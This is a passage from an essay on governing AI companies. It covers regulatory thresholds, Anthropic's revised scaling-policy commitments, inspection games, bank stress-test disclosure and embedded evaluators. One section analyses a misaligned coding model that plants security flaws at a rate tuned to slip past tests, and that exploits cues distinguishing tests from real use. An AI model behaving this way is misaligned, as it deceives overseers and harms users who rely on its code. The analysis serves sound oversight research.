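The dates do not fit this explanation for GPT-5, though. When OpenAI released it in August 2025, President Trump had revoked the American order seven months earlier and California had not yet passed SB 53, so there was no American threshold to stay below. To get below the European one, OpenAI would have had to use half as much compute as it used for GPT-4. OpenAI might have been anticipating a state law, but there is a simpler explanation.

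Epoch AI gives commercial reasons for the decision. Extra post-training improved a model more than the same amount of extra pretraining, and OpenAI lacked the time, data and spare computing power to do the extra post-training on a model as large as GPT-4.5. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI is estimating from outside the company, but nothing in its account suggests that a legal threshold affected the decision.

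Companies also had little reason to avoid the thresholds. Suppose complying with a law costs $5 million and a training run costs $200 million. A company that expects a larger model to sell better would hardly give it up to save the equivalent of 2.5% of the training cost. European carmakers had much more at stake in the emissions test.

There is little direct evidence on whether AI companies avoid regulatory thresholds. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that companies will split up or relabel their systems to escape legal risk categories, but offers no data on AI developers. Researchers could look for bunching by comparing the number of models just below a threshold with the number just above it, before and after the law. They would need accurate figures, but Ansari writes that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on what companies report and have no independent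 technical way to check it. Cloud providers can help to some extent. Software that monitors power and network use has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on training that a company is trying to disguise. Finding few models just below a threshold would therefore be weak evidence that companies report honestly.

Companies have withheld products from Europe, though for other reasons. In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release a new Llama model there and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its dispute with regulators was mainly about training on people's personal data.

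The laws may have changed companies' behaviour in ways that compute figures cannot show, for example by making them write down their safety procedures. But companies also influenced the laws. Anthropic published a safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. California, New York and the EU then began to require such policies by law. Anthropic (2026) counts this among its policy's successes.

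### Why a sincere promise can fail

A company can change a voluntary policy whenever it likes, and may have good reason to. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), arguing that even a well-meaning government with full information may make a promise it will later want to break.

One of their examples is a flood plain; the numbers here are invented. A hundred families would each gain $40,000 by building there instead of on higher ground, or $4 million in all. Floods would do $15 million of damage to their houses, and defences to prevent it would cost $10 million.

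1. Before anyone builds, the government does best to promise that it will never pay for defences. Families who believe this stay away, because each would lose $150,000 to gain $40,000.
2. Once the houses are there, the government does best to build the defences, because they cost $10 million and save $15 million.

The families can foresee this, so they don't believe the promise and they build. The country spends $10 million on something worth $4 million. Economists call the government's plan *time-inconsistent* because it is the best plan when the government makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected happens in between.

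Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow simple rules, so that everyone can see when they break one, and should make the rules slow and difficult to change. They suggested, for example, that new rules take effect only after two years.

An AI company's promise to pause works in a similar way. Much of the benefit comes early, because the promise pushes staff to prepare safeguards, encourages rivals to promise the same and strengthens the case for regulation. Most of the downside comes later, if the company has a powerful new model, unfinished safeguards and rivals close behind.

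### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of promises that if a model reached a given level of dangerous capability, the company would have matching safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

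Version 3.0 (24 February 2026) dropped that commitment. Anthropic now has one list of what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the second list on its own.

Part of Anthropic's reasoning is that its tests did not show as clearly as it had expected when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but unclear results made a weak case. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness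 and economic growth.

Some of the safeguards for more capable models were also more than any single company could achieve alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged in a report that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it says it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Dropping the promise openly was more honest than gaming its own rule in this way.

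Anthropic's main argument, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The careful developer would be like a farmer who plants a refuge when the neighbours do not. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

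OpenAI made its safeguards depend on its rivals' conduct before Anthropic did. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic's critics say that it made an unconditional promise and then treated it as conditional. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it has broken its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments by any AI company worthless. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did. He argues that if the policy had always been conditional, the company could have written that down.

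In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Both sides have a point. The policy allowed revision, so Anthropic did not break it by changing it. But people who relied on the promise wanted to know what the company would do under competitive pressure, and they could learn very little about that from a promise that lapses under such pressure.

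The change is only partly a case of time inconsistency. In Kydland and Prescott's argument, nothing new happens between the two steps, whereas Anthropic learned that its tests were less decisive than it had hoped and that governments were slower to act. It also changed the policy before any pause was required. On the other hand, competition was easy to foresee in 2023, as the warning in the earlier versions shows. By 2026 the promise had already brought much of its benefit, since rivals had copied the policy and lawmakers had drawn on it, while most of the possible downside still lay ahead.

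On 14 May 2025 Anthropic made a smaller revision, removing protection against sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards. It first put the corresponding safeguards into effect that same month. It justified the change by saying that the main danger was large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. This may well be right, but when a company changes a requirement just before it has to meet it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change was sound or merely convenient.

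### What Anthropic still promises

Three promises in the current policy depend on competitors. In these promises, a "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that probably helps double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
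| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the case that worries people most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. In Kydland and Prescott's terms, the new promises are weaker but easier to believe, because they require a delay only when it would hurt the company least. They could also help if rivals made similar promises, since each company would then have less to fear from slowing down. But the companies would need good evidence about one another's safeguards, and Anthropic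 admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In April it stated more clearly that it remains free to pause at any time (Anthropic, 2026), and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July it narrowed the definition of "highly capable" to exclude a model that makes AI research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, if other factors slow progress enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement and had proved hard to define.

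Frequent changes may make the policy more accurate, but they make it harder to rely on. The board has to approve each change, but a new version can take effect the day Anthropic publishes it. Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay would be too long for a technology that changes this quickly, but even a few months' notice would stop the company from loosening a rule as soon as it became burdensome.

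### Slowing down without a promise

Anthropic now publishes safety goals and reports on its progress instead of making hard commitments. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met one goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, by finishing an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons safeguards. Evidently, a company can make progress on goals that aren't binding. But Anthropic chooses the goals and judges its own results, and finishing a research project early doesn't show that it would give up a product launch for safety.

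On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a slowdown that does require it to give something up. It paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if it is dissatisfied with its progress. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier.

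Anthropic slowed down nine months after dropping its promise to pause, which suggests that the promise wasn't its only reason for caution. But a six-week delay, on terms the company chose itself, is weak evidence of what it would do if waiting meant falling behind for good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for going more slowly but still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a reply by thezvi, calls the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

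Amodei also proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. A law that bound every leading company would address both problems, because a careful developer would have less reason to fear its rivals and could not exempt itself. Governments also reverse their own rules, and President Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. But a law would be harder to undo, because Congress would have to vote to repeal it, while a new president can revoke an order alone.

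## Designing AI oversight for a target that adapts

Even a law that binds every leading AI company needs inspectors to check whether the companies obey it. Checks cost money, so inspectors look at only some cases, and companies adjust to how often they are checked. The inspectors adjust too, and this can undo a policy that looks certain to work.

### An inspection game

Suppose a company gains $1 million by breaking a rule if nobody audits it, and loses $9 million if an audit catches it. An audit costs the inspector $1 million and prevents a loss of $20 million if the company is breaking the rule. The company and the inspector each choose without knowing what the other will do.

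Neither the inspector nor the company can settle on one choice. If the inspector always audited, the company would comply and the audits would find nothing, but if the inspector never audited, the company would always break the rule. The stable outcome, or equilibrium, is a rate of auditing and a rate of violation at which neither side gains by changing its own.

If the inspector audits a share a of cases, breaking the rule earns the company on average

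(1 − a) × 1 − a × 9 = 1 − 10a.

This is zero when a is 10%. The company would always break the rule at any lower audit rate and never at any higher one. If companies break the rule in a share v of cases, an audit saves 20v on average and costs 1, so it breaks even when v is 5%. In equilibrium, the inspector audits 10% of cases and companies break the rule in 5%.

Suppose the government raises the penalty from 9 to 19. Breaking the rule now earns 1 − 20a, so the inspector needs to audit only 5% of cases to make it unprofitable. Audits fall by half, but violations stay at 5%, because that figure depends only on what an audit costs the inspector and what it saves. The higher penalty may deter companies at first, but the inspector then finds almost no violations and cuts back on audits until breaking the rule is profitable again.

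If the inspector had kept auditing 10% of cases, the higher penalty would have ended violations. The inspector's response therefore offsets 100% of the penalty's effect. The inspector loses an average of 1 per case both before the change (0.10 from audits and 0.90 from uncaught violations) and after it (0.05 and 0.95). In 1989 the political scientist George Tsebelis used a game of this kind to argue that harsher penalties do not reduce crime.

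### Committing to an audit rate

The inspector does much better by announcing an audit rate and keeping to it. With the original penalty and a rate of 11%, a company that breaks the rule loses 0.10 on average, so companies comply. The inspector then spends 0.11 per case on audits instead of losing 1. The higher penalty now helps too, because a rate of 6% is then enough.

Keeping to the audit rate is hard, though, because once every company complies, audits find nothing, and an inspector who judges each audit by its results will want to stop. The promise to keep auditing is time-inconsistent, like the government's promise never to pay for flood defences. A legislature can help by fixing the number of audits in law or by giving the inspector money that can be spent only on audits. If a public lottery picks the cases, companies can also see that the audits are continuing.

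Many inspectors have a fixed budget and cannot change their audit rate much, so the penalty matters a great deal. Suppose the budget covers 7% of cases. Breaking the rule earns a company 0.30 on average when the penalty is 9 but loses it 0.40 when the penalty is 19, so raising the penalty cuts violations from 100% to zero. The claim that penalties have no effect is therefore the least dependable of the game's results. It holds only if the inspector can respond freely to what audits find and companies calculate their gains and losses exactly.

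Audits also miss some violations. If they catch only half of the violations in the cases they cover, the equilibrium audit rate doubles to 20% of cases and the equilibrium violation rate doubles to 10%.

If only two companies in 100 would ever break the rule, an audit prevents an average loss of at most 0.4, which is less than it costs. An inspector who weighed each audit separately would therefore do none, and those two companies would offend every time. Committing to audit 11% of all cases would still be worthwhile, since for each case it would cost 0.11 and prevent an average loss of 0.4. The most dangerous AI violations may well be rare, which is a strong reason to fix the amount of auditing in advance.

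### Testing a model that may be hiding something

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar game with an AI model that writes software. In each task the model can write secure code or plant a security flaw. A company runs 1,000 tests and releases the model only if it finds no planted flaw. People then use the model 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance the model is misaligned, which here means it prefers to plant flaws once released.

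The model can adapt to oversight without wanting anything in the human sense. It only has to behave as if it were choosing the best strategy, and selection can produce such behaviour without foresight. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment on digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves and evolve. Researchers tried to keep out fast-copying organisms by checking copying rates during particular test periods. The organisms evolved to copy quickly at all other times.

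How much the tests reveal depends on what the model can detect about its situation. The last row of the table is an invented example of the same game.

| A misaligned model's situation | Chance that the tests catch it | Flaws it plants if released |
|---|---|---|
| It plants flaws in 1% of tasks, whatever happens | Over 99.99% | 100 |
| It always knows whether it is in a test | 0% | 10,000 |
| It never knows | 63% | 10 |
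| It recognises one real use in 500 and no tests | 0% | 20 |

A company that assumed a misaligned model would produce flaws in a fixed 1% of tasks would conclude, after 1,000 clean tests, that the chance of misalignment was below 1 in 20,000. But a strategic misaligned model that cannot tell tests from real use has to pick one rate for both. A higher rate gains the model more after release but makes release less likely, and the best rate for it is about one flaw in 1,000 tasks. At that rate it passes the tests 37% of the time, so a model that has passed still has a 27% chance of being misaligned. If the company doubled the number of tests, the model would halve its rate. There would be half as many flaws after release, but the tests would still catch the model only 63% of the time.

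In the invented case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it is unsure and waits for proof that a task is real, so extra tests achieve nothing. In the reverse case, some tests are recognizable as tests, but real use is never recognizable as real. A model that sees no sign of a test will then infer that it is probably in real use and plant flaws, which the more realistic tests can catch. Signs that reveal real use therefore do more damage than signs that reveal a test. Developers who try to make tests realistic should also limit the inputs a released model receives to the kinds they have tested.

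A company can also have people review a random share of the model's real output. Even if the model detects that a task is real, it may have no way to predict whether anyone will check it. If reviewers looked at 10% of the output in the invented case, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20 flaws, assuming they could recognise a flaw when they saw one, which they might not. Kovařík and colleagues also consider a model that causes only harm the tester cannot detect, which no number of tests or reviews will catch.

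The numbers depend on the strong assumptions that the model knows how many tests there are and what result will stop its release, remembers nothing from one task to the next, and gains nothing from honest work. The last assumption has a large effect. By the paper's formula, a model that gained even a thousandth as much from an honest task as from a planted flaw would never plant one, because it would lose too much if it weren't released. If it disliked honest work as much as it liked planting flaws, it would plant them in half of all tasks, and the tests would almost certainly catch it.

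Nobody can measure a model's aims that precisely, so 63% is not an estimate for any real model. Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading such results as estimates. Real models are also less consistent than the one in the game, since some do worse in safety tests they recognise. The argument about giveaways is more useful because it depends less on exact numbers.

### What banks could do with a published stress test

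In the inspection game, the inspector gains by announcing the audit rate but would lose by announcing which cases to audit. Regulators must similarly decide how much of a test to reveal, and American bank regulators have been arguing publicly about this.

Each year the Federal Reserve tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It feeds an invented recession and each bank's accounts into 21 models, which project the bank's losses and income over nine quarters. Since 2020, the result has helped determine how much capital the bank must hold. If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the test and its planned dividends for a year come to 0.5%, its required buffer is 3.5%.

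The Federal Reserve used to describe its stress test models only in outline. In December 2024, industry groups sued for the right to comment on the models and scenarios, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing* (2025). The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) then proposed to publish full documentation every year and ask for comments on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. The Federal Reserve released the current equations and coefficients at the same time.

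American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reports that critics worry banks could use these details to lower their capital requirements. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025), a board member who opposed the proposal, expects banks to game the test. They could buy assets whose risk the published models underestimate, make their balance sheets look safer for the test, or take out temporary hedges that they could not keep up in a real crisis.

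Suppose a bank thinks a certain type of loan would lose 8% in a severe recession, but the published model predicts 5%. On $10 billion of these loans, the test counts $500 million of losses instead of $800 million, so the bank has a reason to make more of them. Other banks can read the same model, and if they all buy the same assets, the whole system becomes most exposed where the test is least accurate.

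Supporters of disclosure have good arguments too. Waller (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, says disclosure will make the regulator more accountable and bring in feedback that improves the models. Banks could also plan better if they knew how a new line of business would affect their capital requirement.

The theoretical case for secrecy is mixed. The economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams show in a mathematical model that a secret test can deter useful investment as well as gaming. Suppose a bank could earn $10 million from loans to small firms, but sees a 20% chance that the secret test penalises such loans, which would cost it $60 million. The expected cost is $12 million, more than the bank would earn, so it doesn't lend, even though there is an 80% chance the regulator would have had no objection. Whether secrecy is worthwhile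 depends on how much bad lending it prevents and how much good lending it discourages.

Nobody has good figures for either. Barr says the proposal accepts that gaming will increase but doesn't estimate by how much. He also points out that the board cannot take back the details once it has published them. It could have kept the models secret and still published them later, so it had good reason to estimate the increase first.

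One part of the proposal does limit gaming of the scenarios. The Federal Reserve would test each bank's balance sheet as of 30 September instead of 31 December, so that it could publish the scenarios for comment after the banks' positions were fixed. Banks could still game the models, which they can study all year.

Disclosure has already slowed updates to capital requirements. In February 2026, the board kept banks' existing buffers until 2027, when it may use models that reflect public comments, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. Barr dissented again, arguing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026) that this freezes the buffers at outdated levels. Yearly consultation will probably make the models slower to change, though a single delay during a redesign doesn't prove that the tests will stagnate.

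Barr would prefer to separate capital requirements from stress test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Banks would then gain less by gaming the test, though a poor result would also have less effect.

### What to publish about AI tests

The best argument for publishing the banks' models is that banks need them to plan. AI companies also need to know which dangers the tests cover and what result would block a release, so regulators should publish both. But neither the company nor the model needs the exact questions beforehand. Questions published online can also end up in training data, and a later model may then recognise them, as Kovařík and colleagues note.

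If testers keep their questions secret, outsiders can't tell whether the test is any good. It may be too easy, or so confusing that a safe model looks unsafe. Outside experts could inspect the questions privately, and the testers could publish them after use, much as a bank regulator could publish a stress test's recession scenario once the banks' balance sheets are fixed. Publishing works only if the company doesn't change the model after the test. The testers would also have to write new questions for the next model.

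Regulators should publish the standard, the scoring method and the number of tests, but draw the questions at random from a large private pool. Companies should also reserve some monitors for checking a model and not use them in its training, since training against a monitor can teach the model to evade it.

### Simulating the response in advance

A regulator could also test a rule on simulated companies first. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) proposes this for AI, and *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) describes such a simulation, though not specifically of AI companies. In each run, 80 firms choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. They learn by trial and error and copy profitable rivals.

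The simulation compares a vague rule with a precise one that firms can check by computer, then tests different ways of enforcing the precise rule. The figures below are averages over 30 runs.

| Rule | Consumer harm (index) | Firms just inside the legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vague, never changed | 0.175 | 36.7% |
| Precise, never changed | 0.202 | 41.1% |
| Precise, with ordinary updates | 0.194 | 40.9% |
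| Precise, with a design against gaming | 0.177 | 38.0% |

When a rule is precise, firms know exactly how far they can go, and more of them end up close to the limit. Under ordinary updates, the regulator adjusts the limit and the audit rate when it sees more harm or more firms near the limit. These updates cut harm by only 4%, from 0.202 to 0.194, and had no reliable effect on how many firms stayed close to the limit. The design against gaming cut harm by 12%, or 0.025, with the same average number of audits.

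That design adds two features to ordinary updates. Audits have a random element, so firms cannot tell exactly how close to the limit they can safely go. The regulator can also step in when it sees signs of harm, even if a firm has technically complied with the rule. In a smaller set of runs, harm was 0.177 with both features, 0.179 without the random element and 0.197 without the check on harm. Ordinary updates with a third more audits gave 0.196. Nearly all the benefit came from the check on harm.

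These results follow from assumed values for how much harm each strategy does, what it costs and how quickly firms learn, none of which were estimated from real firms. The check on harm works because the simulated regulator can see harm, although late and imprecisely. If a real regulator could not see it, the check would do little. The simulation shows that ordinary updating can fail while a check on outcomes succeeds, but it cannot show how often either happens.

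The model also doesn't show that laws should be vague, even though the vague rule did slightly less harm than the best precise one. It leaves out courts and differences in legal advice, where a vague law is likely to cause many of its problems.

Lucas objected to keeping people's decision rules fixed when the policy changes, and his objection applies to simulators too. He still recommended artificial economies in 1980 as cheap laboratories for testing policies. The simulated firms do learn, but they choose only among seven strategies that the author wrote down, and a real company facing a new rule may find a different one.

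Simulators built from language models seem to avoid this problem, because a language model can respond to any situation described in words. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) had 43 models act as an employer choosing between two dishwashers, with and without a minimum wage. With the minimum wage, the models tended to hire workers with more experience, as employers had done in a real experiment. But the increase in experience was 0.08 years when the prompt didn't mention the typical wage and 0.27 years when it did.

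A language model learns how people behave from text written under existing policies. If a regulator asks it about an untried policy, its answer may reflect habits that the policy would change. The model may also have memorised the published experiments that researchers use to check its predictions. Horton and colleagues accept that results from simulated people still need confirming with real ones. Regulators can probably best use simulations to search for loopholes, because they can easily check any they find against the text of the rule.

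*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) applies Lucas's critique to AI tools that advise financial regulators. These tools learn mostly from data collected in ordinary times. In a crisis, banks try to save themselves and stop trusting one another, so the patterns in that data are least reliable when the regulator most needs advice.

### Rules that change on a schedule or a trigger

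Since no simulation will foresee every response, regulators will have to revise their rules. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) examines four sets of AI rules and guidelines from the United States, China and the EU. All four can change, but none specifies what information would lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues think this may be an advantage, since detailed rules cannot anticipate every case. This lack of detail also makes the rules harder for companies to predict.

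Reviews on fixed dates are more predictable and work well against drift, such as the steady growth in computing power that has made the EU's compute threshold cover more models. They work less well against companies that respond to the rule. A company can finish training a model just before a stricter rule takes effect, or move just inside the new limit, as many of the simulated firms did.

Regular reviews also give companies repeated chances to weaken a rule. Barr fears that banks will object to every part of the stress test that raises their capital requirements and keep quiet about the parts that are too lenient. Even if every objection is correct, the test will become easier over time, because nobody with the same resources argues the other side.

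Another option is a trigger, which changes the rule automatically when some measure crosses a set threshold. This is faster, but the measure can then become a target. If the rules tighten whenever companies report more safety incidents, companies have a reason to report fewer.

Chance can also set off a trigger. Suppose a regulator tightens the rules whenever incidents rise by at least 20% in a year. If there are about 25 independent incidents a year and the true risk never changes, the rules will still tighten in roughly one year out of four. With 2,500 incidents a year, that would almost never happen. Triggers therefore suit common, minor failures much better than rare disasters.

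Danielsson and Uthemann describe this problem in finance, where a typical developed country has a systemic crisis about once in 43 years. If a warning system detected 90% of approaching crises and gave a false alarm in 10% of other years, about 82% of its alarms would be false. A regulator who tightened the rules at every alarm would usually do so when no crisis was coming, but would miss the real crisis after learning to ignore the alarms.

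Waiting for better evidence can be worse than acting early if the harm spreads. If a harm doubles every month, a six-month delay makes it 64 times as large, while six months of extra precautions are only six times the burden of one month. Kolt and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that regulators should sometimes act on interim test results. For a similar reason, refuges for insects had to be in place before resistance was common. The argument is weaker when the harm grows slowly or the precaution is hard to reverse.

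Companies cannot learn a rule that keeps changing, so their response is hard to predict. In He's simulation, a regulator that learned by trial and error reduced harm to 0.183 but changed its rules about 15 times as much as the regulator with the anti-gaming design. Regulators can make a rule fluctuate less by averaging results over time, as the Federal Reserve has proposed to do with two consecutive years of stress tests, but the rule will then respond more slowly to a real change.

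### Evaluators inside the company

An outside tester who sees a model for a few weeks before release is unlikely to find out whether the model has learned to hide something. *Embedded evaluators* work inside a company for longer, with continuing access to its models, records and staff. They can compare test results with real use and notice when the company changes a model after testing it. They can also check whether the company carries out the audits it promised, which makes those promises easier to believe.

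American regulators already station examiners at the largest banks. The main risk is regulatory capture, in which examiners who work beside a bank's staff every day come to see problems as the bank does. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and reported that its supervisors were often too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

Evaluators are less likely to go easy on a company if they move between companies, but each move means losing their knowledge of the last company's systems. An evaluator who needs six months to learn a company's systems and leaves after two years spends a quarter of the posting learning. It also helps if someone else pays the evaluators and they can publish findings without the company's approval. However, the company has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and each extra person with access to a dangerous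 model makes theft a little more likely.

The company may adapt to its evaluators too, for example by keeping awkward discussions out of the records they can read. The evaluators should therefore choose which records to examine, at random and without notice. They also need someone outside the company who can act on their findings. If they can report only to its managers, those managers can ignore a warning whenever a delay would be expensive.
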